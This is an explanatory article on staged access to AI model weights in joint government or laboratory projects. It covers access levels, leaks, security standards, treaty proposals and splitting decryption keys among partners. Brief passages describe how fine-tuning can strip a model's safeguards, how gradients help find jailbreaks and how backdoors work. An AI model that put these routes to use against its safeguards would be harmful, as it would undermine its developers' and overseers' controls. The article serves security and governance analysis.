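# Staged access to model weights in joint AI projects between governments or laboratories

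## What a joint AI project can share, and why a copy cannot be taken back

Staged access to model weights divides control over an advanced AI model among the parties that build it. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has that file and enough computers can run the model and alter it. Governments or laboratories that build a model together therefore have to decide who may ask it questions, who may inspect or adapt it, and who may keep a copy of the file. Under staged access, they grant these permissions in levels, and a partner moves up or down as it meets or breaks stated conditions.

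The question matters most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because a model that helps a ministry find flaws in its own software can also help it break into others' systems. Researchers have drafted plans for joint projects between states, but no such project is publicly known to have produced a frontier model. Work on the subject therefore consists mostly of proposals and laboratory results, along with some practical experience from companies that give users different levels of access to their products.

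### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Training sets the weights. The developer starts from random values, has the model predict the next fragment throughout a huge collection of text, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that shrinks it:

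new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

Training a large model occupies clusters of processors for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computation, because the weights stay fixed and the computer only does the arithmetic for each new piece of text.

Fine-tuning trains a model further, starting from its finished weights and using far fewer examples than the original training. It can specialise a model, and it can also undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of the first, so that the second gains some of the first one's abilities. This requires a large number of outputs but no access to the original weights.

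Someone must hold a model's weights for it to run, but the user doesn't have to. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds its argument on the fact that a weights file is both information that people can inspect and copy and, on the right computer, a tool. A developer can let others use the tool without giving them the information. In a joint project, the host is the party whose machines store or run the weights, and a partner is a government or laboratory that does not control the original copy. A partner has hosted access if it uses the model over a network while the weights stay on the host's machines. If it can also examine the model's internal workings, it has white-box access. White-box access may or may not include permission to copy the weights.

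### The parts a project can share or withhold

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) warned that the usual focus on weights can mislead, because data and code matter too. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) break an access decision into which part of the model is offered, what the recipient may do with it (sample from it, inspect it, fine-tune it, modify it), and who the recipient is. A project could make a different decision for each of the parts below.

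| Part | What a holder can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model without asking anyone, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards, copy it again |
| Intermediate versions, saved during training | Resume training in another direction; run a version that predates the safety training |
| Training code | Repeat the training run, given data and computers; study the methods |
| Training data | Train a separate model; check what the original has and has not seen |
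| Algorithmic insights (knowledge of how to train or run models better) | Build a comparable model more cheaply, with no file from the project |
| Outputs | Use the answers; in bulk, distil another model from them |
| Written reasoning (the working a model writes out before its answer) | Check how the model reached an answer; distil from richer material; look for ways round the safeguards |
| Test results | Judge what the model can do without being able to do it; learn where its defences are weak |

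These parts are less separate than they look in a table. Kembery and colleagues point out that users may be able to extract information about one component through access to another, and they suggest that releasing a model's internal reasoning could make it easier to jailbreak, meaning to get around its safeguards with prompts. A project that withholds the weights but gives unlimited access to outputs and reasoning is therefore withholding less than its members may think.

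Withholding a part also does little good if the recipient can easily replace it. Shevlane cites DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs its makers often found offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, which left the chatbot fully usable by anyone who found a substitute for that code online and unusable by everyone else. Shevlane concludes more generally that no amount of "how to" knowledge permits the good uses while blocking the bad ones. For a joint project, dividing a model's files into harmless and harmful portions is therefore a poor substitute for controlling the model's use.

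### Kinds of joint project, and what can go wrong

Allied governments may build a model together, but each has its own intelligence services, and no court above them could force a member to give anything back. A government may instead work with a laboratory, in which case the laboratory usually has the know-how and the state has legal power over whatever is on its territory. For example, Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have committed up to C$150 million and €100 million respectively to LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Montréal. Part of the money is for computing infrastructure built with Canadian firms and part is for an office in Germany, so even these friendly partners face the question of where to store the weights.

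Laboratories can also join with each other under contracts that ordinary courts enforce. The same Mondaq report describes a merger agreement between the Canadian firm Cohere and the German firm Aleph Alpha. A completed merger removes the question of who gets access to the other's weights, since one company then owns every copy. Two laboratories that stay separate still have to settle that question, and they may be competing again in a year.

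Each of these projects faces three dangers. Outsiders may steal the weights by breaking into the network or recruiting an employee. A partner may divert what it lawfully received, by copying it or using it for a purpose the agreement forbids. And the host may seize the project, by its own choice or on its government's orders, and shut out its partners, who then find that they had paid only for remote access to the host's machines.

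Measures that protect the weights against theft, diversion or seizure tend to increase the risk of one of the others. If the only copy is on the host's site, thieves have one target and the other partners have no copy to divert, but the host can easily seize it. If every partner holds a copy, the host gains little from seizure, but each partner's data centre becomes a target and each partner can do as it likes with the file. Theft, diversion and seizure can all leak capability, meaning that a party gains abilities the project meant to withhold. Capability can also leak through distillation, or through people who change employer and take their knowledge of the methods with them.

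### Thirteen minutes

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 10 billion bits each second, so copying the model takes at least 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per weight, it takes at least 27 minutes or so. Real transfers usually take longer because they rarely fill a link. An ordinary portable drive can hold the copy.

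A host can slow this down by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, the same file takes more than nine days to transfer, which gives a monitoring team time to notice. The limit protects only weights that are still on the host's machines, not copies a partner has already received.

Training data can take much longer to copy than model weights. CERN, the European physics research centre, agreed in October 2026 to develop a physics model with the French company Mistral and to give it access to CERN's data, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. CERN holds about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of experimental data, which would take about 25 years to copy at 10 gigabits per second. Weights are so awkward to share because they hold the product of all the earlier spending in a compact form.

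### Withdrawing permission

If the partners fall out under hosted access, the host can cut off the other partner by closing its account. If that partner has its own copy of the weights, a written request to stop using the model does not prevent it from running the model as before.

Shevlane argues that this problem is general because a donor of information cannot later revoke it and the recipient can easily pass it on. Holders of weights can also retrain the model to remove whatever limits the developer built in. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group made a similar point about public release, after which the developer cannot revoke, restrict or monitor anyone's access when a new risk comes to light. A joint project has fewer recipients than a public release and knows who they are. This helps with assigning blame but not much with verifying that a partner has deleted its copy, because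 a partner that shows an inspector an empty disk cannot show that no other copy exists.

Model weights have leaked in two well-known cases. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. The weights were online about a week after Meta began taking requests, according to Brammer's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023). Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). These cases offer little evidence about the odds of a leak from a guarded government site, since both companies wanted wide distribution and protected the files less strictly than such a site would. They are better evidence of why leaked weights can't be recalled, because strangers sharing a file over a peer-to-peer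 network keep no list of who has a copy.

Withdrawing access still limits an expelled partner. It loses future versions, and in a fast-moving field its old model loses much of its relative value. It also still needs computers to run that model. The trillion-weight model above requires processors with more than a terabyte of combined memory, and many times that to serve a large number of users. But old copies can remain dangerous in their own right. Kembery and colleagues raise the possibility that people could use unsecured older models to jailbreak newer ones, and so get closer to the frontier again. The case for ever handing over weights probably depends most on how much an old copy is worth to a determined state, which is an empirical question.

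### History: from staged release to structured access

The vocabulary comes from decisions about public release, not from plans for joint projects. OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 and, fearing its use for fake news and impersonation, published only the smallest of four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what followed:

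| Month in 2019 | Version released, by number of weights |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

During the nine months, OpenAI looked for misuse, found little, and worked with four outside research groups. These partners received the model under a legal agreement, access to a secure interface for sampling from the larger versions, or both. The agreement reads like an early, small-scale version of a joint-project treaty. Partners could use the model only for approved purposes and could not pass it to third parties. They had to send OpenAI a progress report every four weeks and a draft of any paper 30 days before submission. The licence ended with the evaluation period, or earlier if a partner left a serious breach uncorrected for 30 days. The published summary of these terms lists no duty to return or delete the files.

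Meanwhile, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had independently replicated GPT-2 from a public description and a smaller released version, without stealing anything. The Munich student decided against publishing, while the Brown group released a similar model. This is an early example of algorithmic insight spreading without the weights.

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and colleagues proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, instead of the developer, so that auditors with unflattering findings need not fear losing it. Shevlane's 2022 work on structured access shifted the focus from which information to publish to how people should interact with the model. His scheme pairs controls on use with controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can rebuild or retrain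 the model can discard the controls on use. He considered locks for copies that run on a user's own hardware, but judged hosting better suited to structured access. He answered the objection that structured access concentrates power in technology companies by saying that other bodies could make the access decisions, or governments could regulate them.

Access can be staged over time or by level. GPT-2's public release was staged over time, with everyone getting each new version at once and access only expanding. Access staged by level gives different parties different permissions at the same time, as OpenAI did with its research partners. Joint projects need access staged by level, along with the power to move a partner back to a lower level. This is possible with hosted access, but once a partner has a copy of the weights, taking that access away depends largely on the partner's good faith.

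### Whether a joint government project now exists

Several intergovernmental AI agreements of 2026 are further from a joint model than they sound, and news reports on two of them mention no shared model. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries agreed in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China describes as a body for cooperation and global governance. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports that ten governments, including the United States, India and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains and proposed five working groups.

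The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a closer match. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026 to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a common research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is meant to work on frontier models and is expected to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI* instead emphasizes research beyond today's language models, such as models of the physical world and new learning methods.

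Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* gives the fullest account of EFAI's structure. A public consortium of the member states will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The states are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, enough to run about 11,400 graphics processors continuously.

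A joint government project with frontier ambitions has been launched and has a legal plan, but it has no model yet and no laboratory in operation. Its founders have not said which sites will supply the public computing time, so it is unclear who the host would be. The launch document does not set licences for the laboratory's results, models or weights. The declared aim is open science, and if the founders apply that to the weights, there will be no levels of access to administer.

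## The levels of access, and what proposed projects would give each partner

Short of a full copy of the weights, a joint project can give a partner four kinds of access to a finished model. The partner can receive only the model's answers, have the host fine-tune a version for it, examine the weights on the host's machines, or run the model on a sealed machine at its own site. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no shared international standard for levels like these. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, uses three levels: black-box access (questions and answers), grey-box access (a partial view of the internals, or fine-tuning) and white-box access (everything, including the weights). It puts a researcher who reads the weights on the developer's computers at the same level as one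 who takes a copy away. A joint project has to separate these cases, because the host can't recall a copy.

| Level | What the partner can do | What it can verify | What it could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Question the model over a network | How the model performs on the partner's own tests | Transcripts, which in bulk are material for distillation |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Have the host train a version on the partner's examples | How easily further training changes the model or weakens its safeguards | Outputs of the altered version |
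| Hosted white-box access | Study the weights and internal activity on the host's machines | Whether the model contains behaviour that ordinary tests miss | Measurements and working jailbreaks; the weights too, if the host fails to block the transfer |
| Sealed machine at the partner's site | Run the model without sending questions abroad | Whatever the seal lets it see | The machine, with the encrypted weights inside |
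| Full copy | Run, alter and copy the model freely | Anything that the file can reveal | The weights |

### Access on the host's machines

A partner that receives only answers can still learn a lot. A ministry can, for instance, count how many known flaws the model finds in a piece of software. Hurel and colleagues note that testers with this level of access can try only a limited number of inputs, that their choice of questions reflects their own assumptions, and that without knowing the model's design they may be wrong about why it gave an answer. The partner also has no reliable way to tell which version of the model is answering. If the host sent its questions to a weaker version, the partner would have to infer this from disappointing results.

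The host can usually read the partner's questions. A government may refuse hosted access for this reason alone, since its analysts' questions show what they are working on.

A host can make answers more informative by returning log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next fragment of text. If a model answers "Paris", for example, they might show that it gave "Paris" a probability of 92% and "Lyon" 3%. A tester can use these figures to see how close a model came to giving a dangerous answer. They also make distillation more efficient, because each answer carries more information about the model.

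For hosted fine-tuning, the partner uploads examples and the host runs the training. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is a grid of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the altered grid is

W′ = W + B × A

where B has 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 10,000 columns. W contains 100 million numbers, while B and A together contain 320,000, or 0.32% as many. The host could safely let the partner keep B and A, because they do nothing without W. But the add-on fits only one version of one model, so if the host withdraws that version, the partner has to start again from its training examples.

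A partner with fine-tuning access can test whether a model's safeguards survive further training, but can also use that access to remove the safeguards. A host that offers fine-tuning therefore has to screen the uploaded examples and test the altered model before the partner uses it.

With hosted white-box access, the partner's researchers run their own analysis programs on the host's machines. They can read activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a text, and gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. They might use these to look for a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted during training and that a particular phrase triggers. The gradients also help them search for text that defeats the model's safeguards, so a researcher may learn how to break the model without taking any files.

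The host can approve each program before it runs and release only summaries of the results, but heavy restrictions make the inspection less convincing. The partner also needs evidence that the version it inspected is the one answering its questions. The two sides could compare hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file, but the partner would have to trust the machine that computes them.

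### Access at the partner's site

A sealed machine lets the partner run the model on its own premises while a protected part of the processor keeps the weights hidden from it. The partner's questions stay in its own country, and it can keep working if the network link fails. But the partner also has as much time as it likes to attack the machine, so the seal has to withstand a well-equipped state laboratory.

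The host can also require the sealed machine to renew its permission to run the model at regular intervals. If permission lasts 30 days, a partner that the host cuts off has up to 30 days to arrange a replacement, or to misuse the model if it has broken the agreement. Shortening the period protects the host from misuse but takes the same number of days from a partner that needs a replacement. If no renewal is required, the partner in effect has a permanent licence to run one version of the model.

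A full copy removes these dependencies. The partner can fine-tune and test the model in secret, and keep it running through a diplomatic crisis. But the weights don't record which data the developer used or which methods it tried and rejected.

### How RUSI rated the risks

RUSI's access-risk matrix rates combinations of access type and harm type as high, medium or low risk. The ratings came from three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The report draws on 39 experts in total, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff from frontier laboratories. Participants commented on drafts between the workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026. Google supported the project.

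A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for an attack, which would be significantly harder without it. Medium means that the access meaningfully helps, and low means that it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings therefore don't estimate how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative" and want data from real access agreements to refine them. The part of the matrix most relevant to a joint project looks like this, with a dash where the authors considered a combination not applicable:

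| Type of access | Model theft | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering with the model | Jailbreaks | Access that outlives its permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |

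Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. In their scheme, fine-tuning counts as grey-box access, one level below full white-box access, so a partner with less insight into a model can still do more harm with it. Much of this risk comes from tampering that would affect other users. A host can reduce it by keeping each partner's altered version separate from the one everyone else uses.

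The high rating for training data suggests that a project would get limited protection from withholding only the weights. Someone who knows the data, the processing steps and the methods for making a model behave as intended has much of what they need to build a similar one.

The matrix is less helpful for choosing between hosted inspection and a full copy, because it has only one row for reading the internals. That row covers both a researcher who sees a few selected activations and one who has all the weights, and its theft rating is high throughout. The matrix also covers only outside evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators or law enforcement. Many of the safeguards in the report are contract terms, such as a duty to destroy data and a ban on logging answers for distillation. These terms can restrain a small evaluation company, which can be sued and depends on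 its reputation, far better than they can restrain a foreign ministry of defence.

### Conditions for moving up and down

According to *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024), frontier AI companies have tended to decide case by case who gets which kind of access. OpenAI's safety framework at the time, for example, provided for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed propose that companies publish Responsible Access Policies. Each company would test what its model can do under each style of access and assess the risk from each category of user. It would also commit in advance to the conditions under which it would "roll forward" a group's access or "roll back" access it had already given.

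The assessment of users covers their goals, resources, available time, and skill at drawing out a model's capabilities. A state partner is likely to have plenty of resources, time and skill, and its goals may not be harmless. It can get more out of hosted fine-tuning than an ordinary customer can, so a host that tests with ordinary customers in mind will underestimate the risk. Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a trial period on a closely monitored hosted version. They advise special caution about access that a company can't take back, such as downloadable weights.

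The proposal is for companies, which can make these decisions alone. In a joint project, the members also have to agree on who declares a breach. Suppose a partner loses fine-tuning access if it fails to report a break-in within 72 hours. If only the host can declare a breach, it can use the rule as a pretext for cutting off an inconvenient partner. If every member has to agree, the offender can block its own demotion. A workable rule needs a decision-maker that neither the host nor the accused partner controls, and a procedure for restoring a demoted partner's access.

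#### Security

The usual yardstick for a site's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a site could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers that the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
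| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no AI company had reached SL3 on this scale, and considered SL4 or SL5 necessary against a determined state. His assessment is from September 2024, and laboratories have had two years since then to improve their defences. A joint project that uses a company's systems should still establish their current security level before it discusses which partners to admit.

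The weights are only as safe as the weakest site that stores them. If the host reaches SL4 and a partner with a full copy reaches SL3, a hostile state will attack the partner. A partner with hosted access needs less security, because a thief who breaks into its network finds transcripts and credentials but no weights. Hurel and colleagues found, however, that stolen credentials and accounts left open when no longer needed increase the risk under every type of access. They recommend hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically.

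High security also affects who can work on the model. Belfield describes government sites that admit only citizens, investigate employees' finances and private lives, ban personal devices and put staff in small windowless rooms. He expects such rules to slow research and make it harder for AI companies to recruit and keep staff. In a joint project, a host that admitted only its own citizens would also exclude its partners' researchers, so the partners would need security clearances that they all recognise.

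#### Purpose and danger

Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only the access they need for a particular task, and that developers put a time limit on it. By the same logic, a joint project could give different levels of access to different bodies within one government. A foreign ministry that wants translations needs only the model's answers, while a safety institute looking for hidden behaviour needs white-box access, but neither needs its own copy of the weights.

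*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European public laboratory that would decide how to release each model mainly by how dangerous it is. The plan was written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The laboratory would publish the weights of models that pose little risk. If a model was too dangerous for that, the laboratory would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell only their answers.

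Under this plan, access narrows for every recipient as models improve, however trustworthy the recipient is. A firm might hold the weights of an older model but only be able to query the newest. The laboratory could restrict access this way without recovering any files, because the stricter rule would apply only to new models. But it has to recognise that a model is dangerous before it hands over the weights.

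### What the host fears, and what its partners fear

A state with a lead in AI has good reasons to keep the only copy. Theft would cost it the advantage that it had spent the most to gain, and the loss would be permanent. Each additional site also gives thieves another chance. If thieves have a probability p of breaking into any one site in a year, independently of the others, the chance that they succeed at one or more of n sites is

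1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each site has a 2% risk, nine sites have a combined risk of about 17%. These figures are made up, and real sites would differ in quality and share some software flaws. But sharing copies increases the danger even if every ally is honest. It also lets each ally's spies, companies and future governments use the model in ways the host might never discover.

Belfield takes this fear seriously and argues that allies can ease it. The United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its closest partners, and a joint project could place its computing clusters in the United States, under American security. This is a good argument for letting allies join, but a weaker one for giving them copies of the weights, because it reassures the United States mainly by keeping them in the country.

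A partner has an equally strong reason to distrust hosted access, because it contributes things it can't take back in return for a service the host can stop. Once its scientists have shared what they know and its money has gone into the host's data centre, the host needs it less. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the wartime Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. A modern partner's hospitals, tax offices and cyber-defences might rely on the model, so even a hint of disconnection could win the host concessions in an unrelated trade dispute. The host could also apply pressure without cutting off the service, by delivering new versions late or limiting the number of questions.

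Petropoulos and colleagues see this kind of dependence as a reason for Europe to build its own models. They argue that Europe's "digital sovereignty" is at stake as AI becomes central to cybersecurity. Belfield points out that allies also have bargaining power. The Netherlands and Taiwan have companies essential to the chip supply chain, and Britain and Canada have researchers. If the United States shut them out, they could try to build a rival project with European money. He calls this "very much a second-best alternative", partly because the East Asian allies rely on American military protection.

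A full copy of the weights would keep a partner's existing services running if the host suddenly ended the partnership, but it would not secure the next model or more chips. A partner that mainly fears sudden disconnection could therefore accept a sealed machine with a long renewal period instead. One that fears falling permanently behind needs the training methods, trained staff and a share of the chip supply, and may gain more from these than from the weights.

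### Shipping the weights under licence

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and AI companies, and offers two ways to give its members access. In one, users in all the participating countries send questions to a central service. In the other, the project transfers the weights to a licensed entity in each country, such as a company or public agency. The entity could fine-tune the model for local uses and sell access within its country. Belfield prefers the central service for security, but notes that members may want the weights and that a nearby data centre can deliver answers faster and more efficiently.

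He compares the second option to a central plant that makes low-enriched uranium and ships it to nuclear power stations abroad. An international agency would oversee the transfer and monitor the licensed entities to prevent copying and dangerous fine-tuning. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the equivalent job in a nuclear programme.

The comparison with nuclear fuel works as a division of labour. A country can have nuclear electricity without an enrichment plant, and it could have a frontier model adapted to its own language and laws without a training cluster. The comparison is less reassuring about security. Low-enriched uranium must be enriched further before anyone can make a bomb from it, whereas the weights the licensed entity receives already contain all the model's abilities. Inspectors can weigh fuel and notice when some is missing, but copying a file leaves the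 original in place. A fuel supplier can also apply pressure by refusing the next delivery, because a reactor uses up its fuel, whereas a model can run indefinitely on the same weights.

Belfield's proposal would give the project some leverage over licensed entities through its control of chips. The project would buy the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and sell or transfer them to licensed entities after using them for training. Licensed entities would then have enough computing power to run the model but would be less able than the project to train a successor.

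Belfield models the partnership on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which sorts allies into tiers that reflect what they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. He expects the other members to have little formal say. The United States would make most decisions after notifying or consulting them, and they could object or leave. A member with a licensed entity may still have the weights after leaving, which makes its threat to leave more credible and gives the United States another reason not to send the weights.

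Belfield ranks an allied project second for security, behind a purely national one and ahead of a private one, and last of the three for feasibility. He still favours it because he expects it to be more legitimate, safer and less alarming to rival states.

The European laboratory in *Building CERN for AI* would also license weights, but only to firms and only for models in the middle category of danger. Its first members would be European Union and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would approve major decisions about releasing models, with votes weighted partly by investment. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that tiers of membership could later let in more countries while protecting sensitive technology, with the most trusted partners getting the most access.

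The plan spreads less sensitive research across Europe but puts sensitive work in a central facility, so one member state would have the most dangerous models on its territory. European members would depend on that state and on the laboratory's management instead of on an American host. They would have more say over both than a customer of an American company does, since member states would appoint, and could replace, the laboratory's director.

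### Dividing control among founding members

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes a project in which no founder could use the weights alone. Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

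Holding one of these parts gives a founder no access to the model. Under the draft treaty, a country outside the project can buy hosted access to models that the project decides to open up. To qualify, it must not attack members or train models above a set size without permission. Members get this access too, along with profits, votes and the right to buy frontier chips. The treaty lists no right for them to inspect, fine-tune or copy a model. A member such as Germany and a non-member that meets the conditions would therefore both be guaranteed only a model's answers. The project would bar countries that break the rules from all AI-related trade.

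The encrypted parts are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has succeeded. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, and Forethought considers the possibility that Washington takes full control of them. With nine founders, decryption requires six, so the United States would need five others. But the same rule would let six of the other eight decrypt the weights without the United States, which Washington may be reluctant to accept. The encryption also protects the weights better in storage than in use. A model has to be in usable form while it runs, so if it runs on ordinary processors in an American data centre, the American authorities can reach it there.

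Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Encryption is weakest while a model is running, and a partner that saw the host taking over a running model could shut it down. The proposal does not specify whether one leader could do this alone. If one could, any founder could halt the whole project over a grievance, and an intruder would need to compromise only one switch. If several had to agree, the host might have time to disconnect the switches first.

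Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders would share 15%, and countries in good standing would receive 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

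The second requirement appears in Forethought's explanation of the plan but not in its draft treaty, and leaving it out could change who controls the weights. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the entire 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, of those votes, which is just over two-thirds. Unless the treaty counted non-voting shares in the total, the United States could then decide alone whether to release the weights.

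The plan is inspired by Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as proof that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions required another 12.5% from other members. For some decisions, including those on budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%.

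Intelsat's members had free access to all its inventions, technical data and information. In its 2025 study, Forethought suggested that an AI project might similarly give a small group of founders "full technological access" and others less. The 2026 draft treaty contains no such right. The 2025 study also gives reasons to expect the United States to be less generous this time. AI would have more important military uses than communications satellites did. Even in the satellite era, armed forces built separate classified systems, and American rules on arms exports made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information about them.

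Sharing satellite designs was also less risky. The American government controlled the rockets, so a member with a complete set of drawings still had no way to put its own satellite into orbit. Control over chips might restrain partners in an AI project in the same way, but the United States relies on Dutch and Taiwanese companies to make them. Any partner that already owned enough chips could also start running a copied model the same day.

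## Dividing the weights or their keys among partners

Under Forethought's plan, no founder could open the model's weights alone. Cryptographers have known how to arrange this since 1979, and it costs almost nothing. A project can lock a file so that any six of nine governments can open it together, but a group of five learns nothing about its contents. Using the model while the file stays locked is much harder, and researchers have mostly tested methods for this on models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

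### Encrypt the file, then divide the key

The simplest way to divide a model among nine partners is to split the weight file into nine pieces and give one to each. The partners would need every piece to run the model, so one lost disk or one hostile partner could make it unusable. Each partner would also hold a ninth of the weights in readable form.

Encrypting the whole file once works better. A cipher scrambles the weights with a key, typically a random 256-bit number. Every partner can then store the full encrypted file, which is useless without the key, so the project only has to divide the key.

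Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, explains why the key needs its own form of protection. Encrypting it with another key means that the second key must be protected too. If the project keeps the key in one place, a single accident or act of sabotage can make the encrypted file unreadable, and if it keeps copies in several places, thieves have more targets. Shamir's solution, which he calls a threshold scheme, is to turn the secret into n shares, any k of which are enough to rebuild it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

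Each share is about as large as the secret. If nine founders applied the scheme directly to a trillion-weight model, each would store a terabyte-sized share, and the project would have to send out nine new terabytes whenever it replaced the shares. If they split the model's encryption key instead, each share would be about 32 bytes.

Cutting the key into nine strips, one for each founder, would be a mistake. A ninth of a 256-bit key is 28 or 29 bits, so eight founders who pooled their strips would have at most about 540 million possibilities left to try, which a computer could do quickly. Physical locks would also be a poor choice, because they would require too many locks and keys. In Shamir's puzzle, eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. For six of nine governments, the same reasoning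 gives 126 locks and 56 keys per government.

### An example with three partners

Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three partners should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x

The arithmetic wraps around at 17, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each partner receives the height at another point:

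| Partner | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A (x = 1) | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| B (x = 2) | 7 + 10 = 17, remainder 0 | 0 |
| C (x = 3) | 7 + 15 = 22, remainder 5 | 5 |

If A and B combine their points, they see that the line goes from 12 to 0 in one step. The slope is therefore −12, which equals 5 when numbers wrap around at 17. They go back one step from A's point and get 12 − 5 = 7, the secret.

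A alone knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12; if it were 1, the slope would be 11; and if it were 16, the slope would be 13. Because each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope and all 17 slopes were equally likely, A's share contains no information about the secret, and a faster computer would not help A find it.

For a higher threshold, the project uses a curve instead of a line. To require k shares, it uses a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients. For a 256-bit key, it also replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

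The person or machine that splits the key into shares has the whole key, so the partners must trust that person or machine to delete it afterward. They can avoid this by generating the key jointly, but that doesn't help if someone already has an unencrypted copy of the weights.

### Six of nine founders

A footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of its proposal, suggests Shamir's scheme or something similar for the rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt the weights. With nine founders, the project would use a polynomial with five random coefficients and give each founder one share. Any six founders could rebuild the key, and any four could block it by refusing. The project could lose three shares and still decrypt the weights.

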